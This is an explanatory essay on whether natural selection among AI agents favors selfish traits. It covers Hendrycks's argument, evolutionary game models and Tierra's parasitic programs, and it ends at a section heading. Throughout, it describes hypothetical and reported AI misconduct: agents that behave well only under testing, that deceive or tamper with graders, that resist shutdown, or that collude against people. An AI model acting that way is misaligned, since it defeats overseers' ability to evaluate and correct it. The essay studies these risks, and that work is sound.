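# Does Selection Among AI Agents Favor Selfish Traits? The Evidence from Artificial Life

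## The claim that selection will make AI agents selfish

Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. Since 2023, several researchers have argued that it will act on artificial intelligence (AI) as well as living things, and in particular on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. They expect companies and armies to keep copying the agents that compete best, and they expect those agents to be selfish, deceptive and inclined to gather power, whatever their makers wanted. The fullest statement of the argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

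Hendrycks draws many examples from animals, such as lions that kill the cubs of rival males and cuckoos that leave their eggs in other birds' nests. Software offers a closer comparison. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in artificial systems, have let computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for room in a computer's memory. Cheats spread in some of these populations, and cooperation held in others. *Introduction to Digital Evolution*, a guide to this kind of work, distinguishes it from simulation because the programs actually inherit, vary and reproduce at different rates, so they evolve just as plants and animals do. A mathematical modeler writes down the advantages and disadvantages of a selfish act, but in a population of programs these follow from what the programs do to one another, and the experimenter may not have foreseen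 them.

The experiments are therefore evidence about selection on software, but it is harder to tell how much they show about AI. As the same guide stresses, evolution can work differently under different rules, and a very short program in a sealed block of memory is subject to different rules than a commercial AI product.

### What natural selection requires

The usual list of requirements comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought it perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. It has three conditions:

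1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, function or behavior.
2. Differential reproduction: individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population will evolve as long as these conditions hold. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) points out that they require neither a particular mechanism of inheritance nor scarce resources. Cultural transmission would therefore work as well as genes, and selection occurs even when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, provided one divides faster than the other.

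They also don't require anything alive. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues gave RNA molecules a copying enzyme and chemical building blocks. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. If each started from a single molecule and grew unchecked at those rates, the mutants would outnumber the originals by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled once a minute, so neither had an advantage.

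The two molecules differ in fitness, which is the number of copies a variant leaves relative to its rivals. As the RNA shows, a variant's fitness depends on its environment, so the same two variants can be equally fit in one test tube and very unequal in another. A question such as "are deceptive AIs fitter than honest ones?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies who or what is copying the AIs and how it selects which ones to copy.

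Selfishness and altruism are also defined here in terms of copying. A selfish trait is a heritable trait that raises its bearer's own copying at the expense of others, while an altruistic trait lowers its bearer's own copying and raises that of others. Neither requires a motive. Lewontin's review describes an example in the mold *Neurospora*, whose cells can carry a mixture of normal and abnormal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that release energy from food). In a mutant called "poky", the abnormal mitochondria take over, apparently by suppressing the replication of the normal ones. This trait is selfish by the definition above, even though mitochondria have no motives. In another mold, *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle likewise displaces the normal kind inside the organism. Selection among the particles favors the abnormal kind, but selection among whole organisms opposes it, because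 molds that end up with only the abnormal kind die. The mixture therefore persists.

Cooperation is a broader term for any behavior that benefits others, whether it helps or harms the cooperator. The difference matters because cooperation that helps the cooperator can spread without special help, whereas altruism seems at first sight like something selection should remove.

### Programs that copy themselves

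A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with errors and competes with others for memory and processor time. In *Evolution and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ecologist Thomas Ray, who built the early artificial life system Tierra, treated processor time as the organisms' energy and memory as the material from which they build their bodies. Later work has mostly kept this analogy.

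In the classic design, the organism's genome is a list of simple machine instructions, some of which carry out the copying. When the processor runs the program, it copies its own instructions, one by one, into another stretch of memory. Occasional copying errors are the mutations. The copy then starts running too. Since memory is finite, some programs must be deleted, and over many rounds the population fills with descendants of the programs that were copied most. *Introduction to Digital Evolution* tests whether a program truly replicates itself by asking whether a mutation could leave it unable to do so.

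The idea came partly from the computer viruses of the 1980s, which copied themselves from machine to machine but did not evolve. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Steen Rasmussen was the first to add mutation, using Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's resources, but many of the mutants were too unstable for proper experiments. A year later, Ray created Tierra and stopped programs from writing outside their allotted memory. This made it harder for them to overwrite one another, and the experiments worked.

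Fitness in Tierra is implicit, meaning that it depends only on how well a program survives and copies itself. Other systems use experimenter-defined fitness, where a score or reward decides how much a program reproduces, much as a breeder decides which dogs will have puppies. AI companies also test their products and choose among them, so it matters a good deal which kind of experiment produced a result.

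Ray reported organisms that exploited others for information or energy, and warnings about AI now rely on findings of this kind. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems may soon become able to evolve in the full Darwinian sense. They distinguished a breeder scenario, in which humans control what reproduces and by what standard, from an ecosystem scenario, in which copying and selection go on without human control. They wrote that in an ecosystem, replicators that serve only their own copying "reliably" come to cheat, exploit, deceive and manipulate others, even when the replicators are very simple. "Reliably" may be too strong, because in *Tapes Together Strong*, an experiment from September 2026, self-replicating programs discovered non-destructive strategies on their own and then kept to them,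 even where cooperating took several steps of computation.

### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

The case for the premise about AI development begins with Lewontin's conditions, which AI meets easily. Systems vary because developers build many different ones and customers adapt them to different uses. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify existing models, reuse their designs and training data, or imitate a competitor's product. People adopt some systems far more widely than others. Hendrycks counts adoption as reproduction, writing that the web browser Chrome "propagated" when users downloaded it and rivals imitated it.

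By this standard, many things evolve. Hendrycks's own table includes car designs, musical genres and legal systems, none of which has threatened to replace humanity. The premise therefore needs more than the bare conditions for evolution. Hendrycks accepts this, and calls the danger "a question of degree" in lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. On this account, speed and competition make the degree high. A human generation takes decades, while software could pass through many generations in minutes. Competition strips people of real choice, because a firm that lets AI agents handle more of its work, with fewer checks, will undersell a firm that does not. In war the pressure is worse. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, and a certainty of defeat if they alone refuse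 to do so.

Hendrycks considers the objection that AI agents, like dogs, are products of artificial rather than natural selection, and he rejects the distinction. He argues that a manager who picks the most competitive AI because the market will punish any other choice is acting on behalf of natural selection, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. This makes the premise easier to accept but arguably less alarming. If a customer's choice of the most useful product counts as natural selection, then selection can dominate AI development while human preferences still decide much of what gets copied. The alarming conclusion follows only if competition also pulls those choices away from what people want.

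The premise about selfish behavior rests on several advantages that Hendrycks thinks an unscrupulous agent would have:

- An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes win where the first cannot.
- When owners cannot tell whether an AI is useful or only looks useful, looking useful is enough to get it adopted.
- Of two AIs, the one that is awkward to switch off is likelier to be running next year.
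- An agent with more resources and influence does its assigned work better, and so wins wider adoption.

Testing will not reliably weed out such agents. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions only during emissions tests, and a capable AI might likewise behave well only while someone was checking. Hendrycks adds that a few careful developers cannot solve the problem, because others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs. He presents all this as likely by default but allows that altruistic AIs might be the fittest.

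### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness as "egoistic or nepotistic behavior which increases propagation, often at the expense of others". The word "nepotistic" extends the definition to behavior that favors one's own kind. According to an appendix to the paper, AIs that are altruistic toward other AIs but not toward humans therefore count as selfish, because an altruist who helps its relatives is helping copies of its own information. By the same reasoning, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish at the level of the genes it shares with the hive.

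Biologists have long reasoned this way, but it changes what evidence could count against the thesis. AIs that cooperated closely with each other would still be selfish in Hendrycks's sense if they didn't extend that cooperation to humans. An experiment in which digital organisms evolve to help their relatives is therefore evidence against the idea that selection always produces ruthless individuals, but not against Hendrycks's conclusion about humans.

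Hendrycks's examples stretch the word "selfish" further. He calls an AI selfish when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless, or when it helps people build AIs that are harder to interpret. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. But a trait can expand an AI's influence without leading to more copies of it. An AI manager that lays off a thousand workers has harmed them, but the layoffs are a selfish trait in the evolutionary sense only if managers of that type get copied more. Even then, the trait might not have caused the extra copying. If the best-selling model happens to flatter its users, flattery will spread with it even if it did nothing to increase sales. The more exact conditions that Hendrycks borrows from Godfrey-Smith require that a trait help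 cause the difference in reproduction.

### Why cooperation might not extend to humans

Hendrycks concedes that nature is full of cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed. Sterile worker ants spend their lives serving their colony. In some chain-forming bacteria, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. But Hendrycks argues that each mechanism behind such behavior works only within limits, and that humans will fall outside them.

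Reciprocity means helping another party in expectation of a return, either from the same partner or through a good reputation. It lasts as long as the other side has something to give. Hendrycks observes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and argues that AIs far more capable than people would have as little reason to cooperate with us. The slides extend the point to trade, which would become less valuable to the AIs as they advanced.

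Kin selection favors help to relatives because they tend to carry the same heritable traits. It looks even worse for humans, because AIs would be far more closely related to one another than to any person and so would favor each other. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards. Costly help to kin spreads when the ratio of cost to benefit is smaller than relatedness. The error doesn't change the conclusion, since humans and AIs are almost unrelated.) Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, has a similar problem, because groups made up only of AIs will do better than mixed groups once people add nothing to them. Competition between groups can also make their members hostile to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees, which are helpful within their troop and vicious toward other troops.

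Very intelligent agents might reason their way to morality, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and the AIs act on them. For example, an AI that tried to maximize the total happiness of all sentient beings might decide that digital minds use space and energy more efficiently than people do.

Hendrycks has more hope for mechanisms that humans would have to build: well-designed training incentives, an internal "artificial conscience" that blocks an AI's harmful actions, and institutions, including coalitions of AIs that restrain any member that turns against the others. Each has weaknesses, and a coalition of AIs might collude against its human partners.

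The arguments about reciprocity and group selection both assume that humans will have nothing left to offer, an assumption that has little to do with evolution. While people still own the computers and decide which models to run, an AI can get copied by pleasing them, and "being useful to its user" is the first item on Hendrycks's own list of traits that could raise an AI's fitness. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the related objection that selection does not by itself imply selfishness, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

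### Four claims to test

Hendrycks's argument runs together four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One premise of the claim is that selection acts on AI strongly enough to override what developers intend. Facts about deployed systems matter more here than any experiment. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. Müller and colleagues doubt that this control will last. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarized their reasoning in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, writing that unless control over reproduction is perfect, it selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The dispute is partly about timing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry acknowledged in *Reply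 to Boudry* (2026) that Boudry agrees uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but he thinks they overstate how close it is.

Another is that selection, where it does act, favors selfish variants over cooperative ones. This is the claim that artificial life can test most directly. But mutation can delete a program's code for helping others, and the program then looks just like a cheat. To show that selection spread the cheating, an experimenter needs to compare the results with a neutral control, a run with copying and mutation but no selection.

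Another claim is that the favored variants will include power-seekers, agents that acquire more resources, influence or protection from shutdown than their task needs. Hendrycks is more careful about this in his appendix than in his main text. There he explains that selfishness does not entail power-seeking, because an agent that hoards resources may leave fewer copies than one that gives some to its offspring. Power-seeking in an AI also would not show that selection caused it. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich set aside a separate argument, instrumental convergence, that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal and so may appear in advanced AI that never evolved.

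The last claim is that humans will be harmed. Müller and colleagues argue that efficient replicators will eventually divert resources that people need, and that this doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates its mammalian hosts without any. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) presents a model in which selection can instead favor a mixture of behavior that benefits humans and behavior that serves the AI, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either does alone. Under other conditions, selection in the model favors no behavior that benefits humans. Populations of digital organisms usually include nothing that represents a human, so an experiment can show that parasites spread among programs without showing whether they would also exploit people.

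## Mathematical models of when selfish traits spread

Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen responded with *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, asking why the paper contained no model. Cowen wrote that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% but supported this with verbal arguments, though evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He wanted a model that included two simple ideas. One is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please people, at least for a while. The other is that people can make contracts with AIs, as employers do with workers, and can stop investing in AIs that shirk.

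Biologists had worked out much of the necessary mathematics by the early 1970s. Since Cowen's post, several researchers have adapted it to AI.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma in a well-mixed population

The simplest model of selfishness is a game between two agents that meet once. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. A defector gives nothing and pays nothing. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, starts from these payoffs:

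| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Agent defects | b | 0 |

This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose b is three copies, c is one copy, and every agent would leave two copies if it never played. Two cooperators that meet leave four copies each, while two defectors leave two each. But an agent leaves one more copy by defecting, whatever its partner does.

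Now take 100 agents, 90 of them cooperators, in a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Both kinds have a 90% chance of a cooperative partner, so both gain 2.7 copies on average from other agents' help. Cooperators then pay their cost and leave 3.7 copies each, while defectors leave 4.7. That makes 333 new cooperators and 47 new defectors, and the cooperators' share has dropped from 90% to 87.6%. Repeating the calculation gives:

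| Generation | Share of cooperators | Copies per cooperator | Copies per defector | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.70 | 4.70 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 72% | 3.16 | 4.16 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.05 | 3.05 | 2.70 |
| 15 | 4% | 1.13 | 2.13 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The defectors take over even though their own copying rate falls by more than half. Both types receive the same amount of help from cooperators, but cooperators copy themselves less than defectors do because they also give help. By generation 20, almost no cooperators remain.

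Cowen's pleased customers could face the same problem. If companies use AI agents to bargain with one another, each may prefer an agent that takes without giving, and all may end up worse off than they would with cooperative agents. Cowen doubted that people want ruthless assistants, since they don't generally try to hire ruthless employees. That may be so, but selecting agents that please their owners does not by itself protect anyone else. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models such a population, in which 512 people use AI assistants and the less successful users imitate the more successful ones.

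### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, derives it before turning to AI. Let z be an individual's value for the trait and Z the population average. Let w be the number of copies the individual leaves, W the average of w, and z′ the average trait value among its copies. Then:

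Change in Z = Cov(w/W, z) + E[(w/W)(z′ − z)]

The first term is the effect of selection. It is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, so it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies than average. In the game, z is 1 for cooperators and 0 for defectors, so Z is the share of cooperators. In the first generation the term is about −0.024, the drop in that share from 90% to 87.6%.

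The second term is the effect of imperfect copying, and it is zero when copying is perfect. E is an average over the parents, weighted by how many copies each one makes. If errors turned 1% of the cooperators' copies into defectors, the cooperators' share would fall by another 0.9 percentage points in the first generation. In a neutral control, only copying errors and chance can change that share.

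The equation also works with groups in place of individuals. The first term then compares groups with one another, and the second captures what happens inside them:

Change in Z = Cov(Wg, Zg)/W + E[Wg × change in Zg]/W

Here Zg is the share of cooperators in a group and Wg is the average number of copies its members leave. Take two groups of 100 that play the same game as before, but only among themselves:

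| | Cooperators before | Copies from cooperators | Copies from defectors | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 272 | 88 | 75.6% |
| Group B | 20% | 32 | 208 | 13.3% |
| Both together | 50% | 304 | 296 | 50.7% |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows faster. Selection between groups raises the overall share by 6.0 percentage points, while selection within groups lowers it by 5.3.

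The gain lasts only if new groups keep forming with different mixtures, because defectors would eventually take over any group that stayed isolated. The groups must also differ enough. If they had started with 70% and 30% cooperators, the overall share of cooperators would have fallen to 45.7%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* recounts how G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith argued in the 1960s that group selection is inherently weak. Mathematical models supported them, since group selection had significant effects only for a limited range of parameter values.

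### Hamilton's rule

Cooperators did well in the two-group example because they met other cooperators more often than defectors did. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton published a rule that specifies how much more often is enough for cooperation to spread.

Let x be the share of cooperators in the whole population. Suppose that an agent meets its own kind for certain with probability r, and otherwise meets a partner at random. The chance of a cooperative partner is then:

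- for a cooperator, r + (1 − r)x
- for a defector, (1 − r)x

A cooperative partner is worth b, and cooperators also pay c. Their average payoffs are therefore:

- for a cooperator, b[r + (1 − r)x] − c
- for a defector, b(1 − r)x

Subtracting the second from the first leaves rb − c, which does not depend on the share x. Cooperators therefore leave more copies than defectors whenever **rb > c**, whether cooperators are rare or common.

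With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, altruism spreads only if r is above one third. Suppose 10% of the population cooperates. If r is 0.5, the value for full siblings, a cooperator has a 55% chance of a cooperative partner and a defector has a 5% chance. Cooperators leave 2.65 copies on average and defectors leave 2.15, so altruism spreads. If r is 0.25, the value for half-siblings, the chances are 32.5% and 7.5%. Cooperators leave about 1.98 copies and defectors about 2.23, so altruism dies out.

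The same rule applies to the two groups, and in this example group selection and kin selection are two ways of doing the same calculation. When the groups are 80% and 20% cooperators, a cooperator has a 68% chance of a cooperative partner and a defector has a 32% chance. The difference, 0.36, is r, which is just above one third. When the groups are 70% and 30% cooperators, r is only 0.16.

The derivation makes no assumptions about families. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, accordingly treat kin selection as any pattern in which similar individuals meet more often than they would by chance. Neighbors on a grid or network can satisfy this condition if offspring stay close to their parents, and so can copies of one AI model that work mainly with each other. If every agent ran the same model, however, the condition would not hold, because each agent would be no more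 similar to its partners than to any other agent. Selection would also have no variation to act on.

Above the threshold, the average cooperator leaves more copies than the average defector, but cooperation can still count as altruism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* explains that biologists typically call a trait altruistic if it carries a cost, even when its bearer suffers no net loss.

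The Brains Blog's *2. Relatedness and altruism* raises the worry that natural selection is too messy for such a simple rule to be exact. The derivation above is exact only because costs and benefits add up. Suppose instead that two cooperators who meet each gain one extra copy from working together, and that r is 0.2. The cooperators' advantage becomes 0.8x − 0.2, which is negative until a quarter of the population cooperates and positive after that. A more general version of the rule, derived from the Price equation, covers such cases by treating b and c as statistical averages for the current population. This version always holds, but b and c may change as the population does, which makes it less useful for prediction. Experimenters have also tested the rule directly with evolving robots.

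### Repeated encounters

Unrelated agents can also sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly. In direct reciprocity, an agent helps a partner that has helped it. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last.

Now let w be the chance that each round is followed by another. With w at 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each gain 2 per round, or 20 in total on average. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defecting is therefore no longer the better strategy in a population of tit-for-tat players. In general, tit-for-tat can keep defectors from spreading if w exceeds c/b, which is one third here.

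A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each partner and gains nothing back. Ale and colleagues found that reciprocity on its own may be stable once established but cannot invade a population of non-cooperators. They also found that even a little reciprocity greatly lowers the relatedness that cooperation needs. In the running example, tit-for-tat spreads when rare if 20r − (1 − r) is positive, which requires a relatedness r of only about 0.05 instead of 0.33.

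Reciprocal help benefits the helper in the long run, so it is cooperation without altruism. It doesn't require shared traits, so in principle it could arise between humans and AIs. But it does require that the parties are likely to interact again. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested strategies in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas under selection. It reports that when encounters were nearly one-shot, cooperation collapsed and exploitative strategies spread.

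### When people choose which AIs to copy

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models Cowen's first idea. In the model, an AI instance can spend a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans or spend everything on its own replication. Humans try to reward only the helpful instances but make mistakes, so they reward a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If the reward is B, selection favors full helpfulness when rB is at least c, where r = 2s − 1.

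This is nearly Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human judgment in place of relatedness. Suppose the service uses 10% of an instance's resources and the reward is worth 15%. If people reward the right instances 90% of the time, r is 0.8 and the expected advantage is 12%, which is more than the service uses. At 75% accuracy, r is 0.5 and the expected advantage is 7.5%, which is less than the service uses.

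In this model, being useful to humanity in general gives an AI no advantage over other AIs. If helpful AIs make people richer and people then buy more computers for every kind of AI, the self-directed ones gain just as much, so the benefit cancels out, as the cooperators' help did in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Even without rewards, some helpfulness can survive if people restore helpful AIs first after a failure that hits a whole lineage, though the amount may be small. If such failures occur in 2% of training cycles and helping puts an AI at a 10% disadvantage, selection favors helping at most 20% of the time. It favors no helping at all once the AIs' capacity to restore themselves reaches about a fifth of humans' capacity to restore them.

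In *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the outcome also depends on what people reward. In the paper's example, the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. A lineage whose copies always pursue the task dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 80% of copies pursue the task and 20% obey the rule. But in a test environment that rewards only task completion, the task-only lineage grows fastest. People who want well-behaved agents must therefore reward good behavior in the environment where they select them.

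Cowen's second idea, contracts, has a similar problem. Cowen noted that a contract can in theory get the best possible result from an AI that is indifferent to risk. But Brennan and colleagues cite a 1991 finding by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that when a worker has several tasks, strong incentives for one that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the others. A contract that rewards finished code may lead the AI to neglect safety.

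### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

All the models discussed so far assume that offspring resemble their parents, apart from occasional errors. This may poorly describe AIs that design their own successors, since one round of redesign could change almost everything. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* replaces random mutation with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of proposing various successors, and evolution never returns to an earlier program. Humans cannot control what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its successors get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

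Fitness need not rise in this model, because a program might design a worse successor, which might design a worse one still. A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of its whole line of descent, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent", the long-run geometric average of its descendants' mean fitness. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first has 3 descendants and the second has 1,024.

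Harris then also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which only makes more identical copies. Under these conditions, average fitness approaches the highest value that any reachable program can approach. Bad redesigns do no lasting damage, because locked copies preserve whatever worked. Eventually, almost the whole population consists of locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves.

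High fitness is good for people only if they have rewarded the right things. Harris considers an AI whose fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real capability and one from deceiving its human evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2, only a program that is best at both can reach the maximum of 12, so the population approaches the maximum of each. A smaller reward for deception might slow this down, but it would not change the end point.

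The result depends heavily on adding the two parts together. If deception made an AI less capable, or if evaluators often caught it and withdrew computing power, the best program might be honest. In the model, selection for capability does not eliminate deception that still benefits the AI.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the advantage of fooling people, but programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. That concern is realistic, because Brennan and colleagues recount that in an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Nobody has shown that selection produced this behavior. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, add that when an agent improves itself against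 a faulty measure, searching more widely for improvements only leads it to the wrong behavior sooner.

Harsher control can also backfire. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models a case where evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. Real helpfulness reduces an AI's copying by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Helpful AIs do best only if the penalty for seeming self-directed is between about 12% and 56% of an AI's copies. With a weaker penalty, openly selfish AIs do best. With a penalty of 90%, fakers do best, because the evaluators punish some helpful AIs by mistake and never catch the fakers.

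Harris's model doesn't show whether cooperation among AIs would last, because a program's fitness in it depends only on the program itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector's success also depends on how many cooperators there are to exploit. Harris's model also leaves out communication, strategy and coalitions among AIs.

### From conditions to facts

These models answer part of Cowen's complaint. They show that selfishness does not follow from competition alone. In the models, it also depends on who meets whom, how often they meet again, how accurately people reward good behavior, and whether AIs can copy or restore themselves without human help. The models do not show what these conditions are like for real AI systems.

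*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* illustrates how much depends on those values. Its appendix tests 400,000 combinations of assumptions for AIs that rely entirely on human restoration and receive no other reward. Selection favors enough helpfulness for humans to survive in 2.4% of them, or 11.9% when shared failures are more frequent. These percentages are not probabilities of human survival, because the ranges of assumptions are illustrative and nobody has a record of how often such failures happen.

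The models leave out some real features of AI. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilize cooperation in a whole population. They note that such models typically treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them and coordinate what they do. Laws that change along with the technology are also hard to represent in these models.

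Researchers can at least measure some of the payoffs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had three types of agent, all built on the language model Kimi-K2, play against one another. It then used the average payoff for each pairing in replicator dynamics, a standard method in which types that earn more than the population average become more common. The payoffs were measured for those agents in those games, but the modelers still assumed that a higher payoff leads to more copies.

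## Parasites and cheats among self-replicating programs

In 1990, Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. He wrote the first program and set the rules for dividing up those resources, but he did not have to assume any payoffs. Some of the program's descendants soon lost their copying code and reproduced by running their neighbors' code instead.

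### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray explains that programs evolving in a real computer's machine code might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so Ray designed a language of only 32 instructions, in which a mutant had a better chance of working.

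All the programs share a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies one stretch of it and can reserve a second for its offspring. Other programs can read and run the code in both stretches but cannot write there.

Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns. If every turn is equally long, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying themselves sooner. Ray could cancel this advantage by giving longer programs longer turns. However, Ray explored in detail only the ecology of communities where the rules favored short programs.

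Once memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up when it makes an error, such as searching for code that isn't there, so the reaper tends to delete faulty programs early.

Tierra causes mutations by flipping one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, flipping bits at random throughout memory, and occasionally executing an instruction slightly wrongly.

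The last important feature is how a program jumps from one part of its code to another. In most machine languages, a jump instruction gives the numerical address of its destination. In Tierra, a short pattern of 0s and 1s follows the jump, and the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. A jump followed by 0001, for example, leads to the nearest 1110. Ray took the idea from biological molecules, which bind to each other because their shapes fit. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions and does not stop at the program's own boundary, so it can reach several neighboring programs.

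### From the ancestor to the cheats

Ray's original program, the ancestor, is 80 instructions long. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, and reserves that much memory. It then calls its copying code, which copies one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as an independent program. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy. About 375 of these programs fill the memory, and after that they can multiply only as others die.

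Over roughly a billion steps, Ray observed the following sequence:

| Program | Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbor's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own copying code, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Runs the resistant host's copying code |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own copying code and captures parasites' processors |
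| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only beside a similar program |
| Cheat | 27 | Captures processors as they pass between social programs |

A single flipped bit was enough to produce the first parasite. The ancestor marks the start of its copying code with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If the third digit of the first pattern flips, the program has an end marker in its middle. It then calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces an offspring of that length, without the copying code. This offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls the copying code and finds none within itself, the search continues into nearby programs. If an ancestor is in range, the parasite's processor runs the ancestor's copying code and makes another parasite.

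Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. Resistant programs dominated some runs for long periods, while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread. Eventually a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the resistance. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length against the resistant program, and none could invade.

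Running another program's code is also risky, as Ray (1996) later pointed out, because the owner of the code can take over the visiting processor. Hyper-parasites do this with two changes. When their copying code finishes, it jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code instead of returning control to the parasite. The reproduction code then measures the hyper-parasite again and stores its location and length in whichever processor is running it. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. In Ray's runs, this drove the parasites to extinction.

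The social programs came next, and each can copy itself only if a similar program sits just before it in memory. When a social program returns to measure itself, it jumps to the pattern that marks its end instead of the one that marks its beginning. The jump lands on the same pattern in the neighbor's tail, and execution runs on from there into the start of the original program.

Ray thought the social programs evolved because the loss of the parasites had left a population of close relatives. This would fit Hamilton's rule, but Ray didn't test it by varying relatedness, and there is a simpler explanation. Cooperating let the programs use shorter patterns, which helped make them 24% shorter than the ancestor and therefore quicker to copy. Catching a neighbor's jump also seems to do a program no harm, so there is no sign that the social programs were altruistic.

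Their cooperation was vulnerable when a processor passed from one program to the next. The 27-instruction cheats sat between two social programs and caught the processor as it passed. A cheat stored its own location and length in the processor, then sent it to the social program's code, past the part where that program would have measured itself, so the processor copied the cheat instead. Ray reported that these cheats eventually invaded the social communities, which was the last stage he described.

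### Why parasites spread but did not take over

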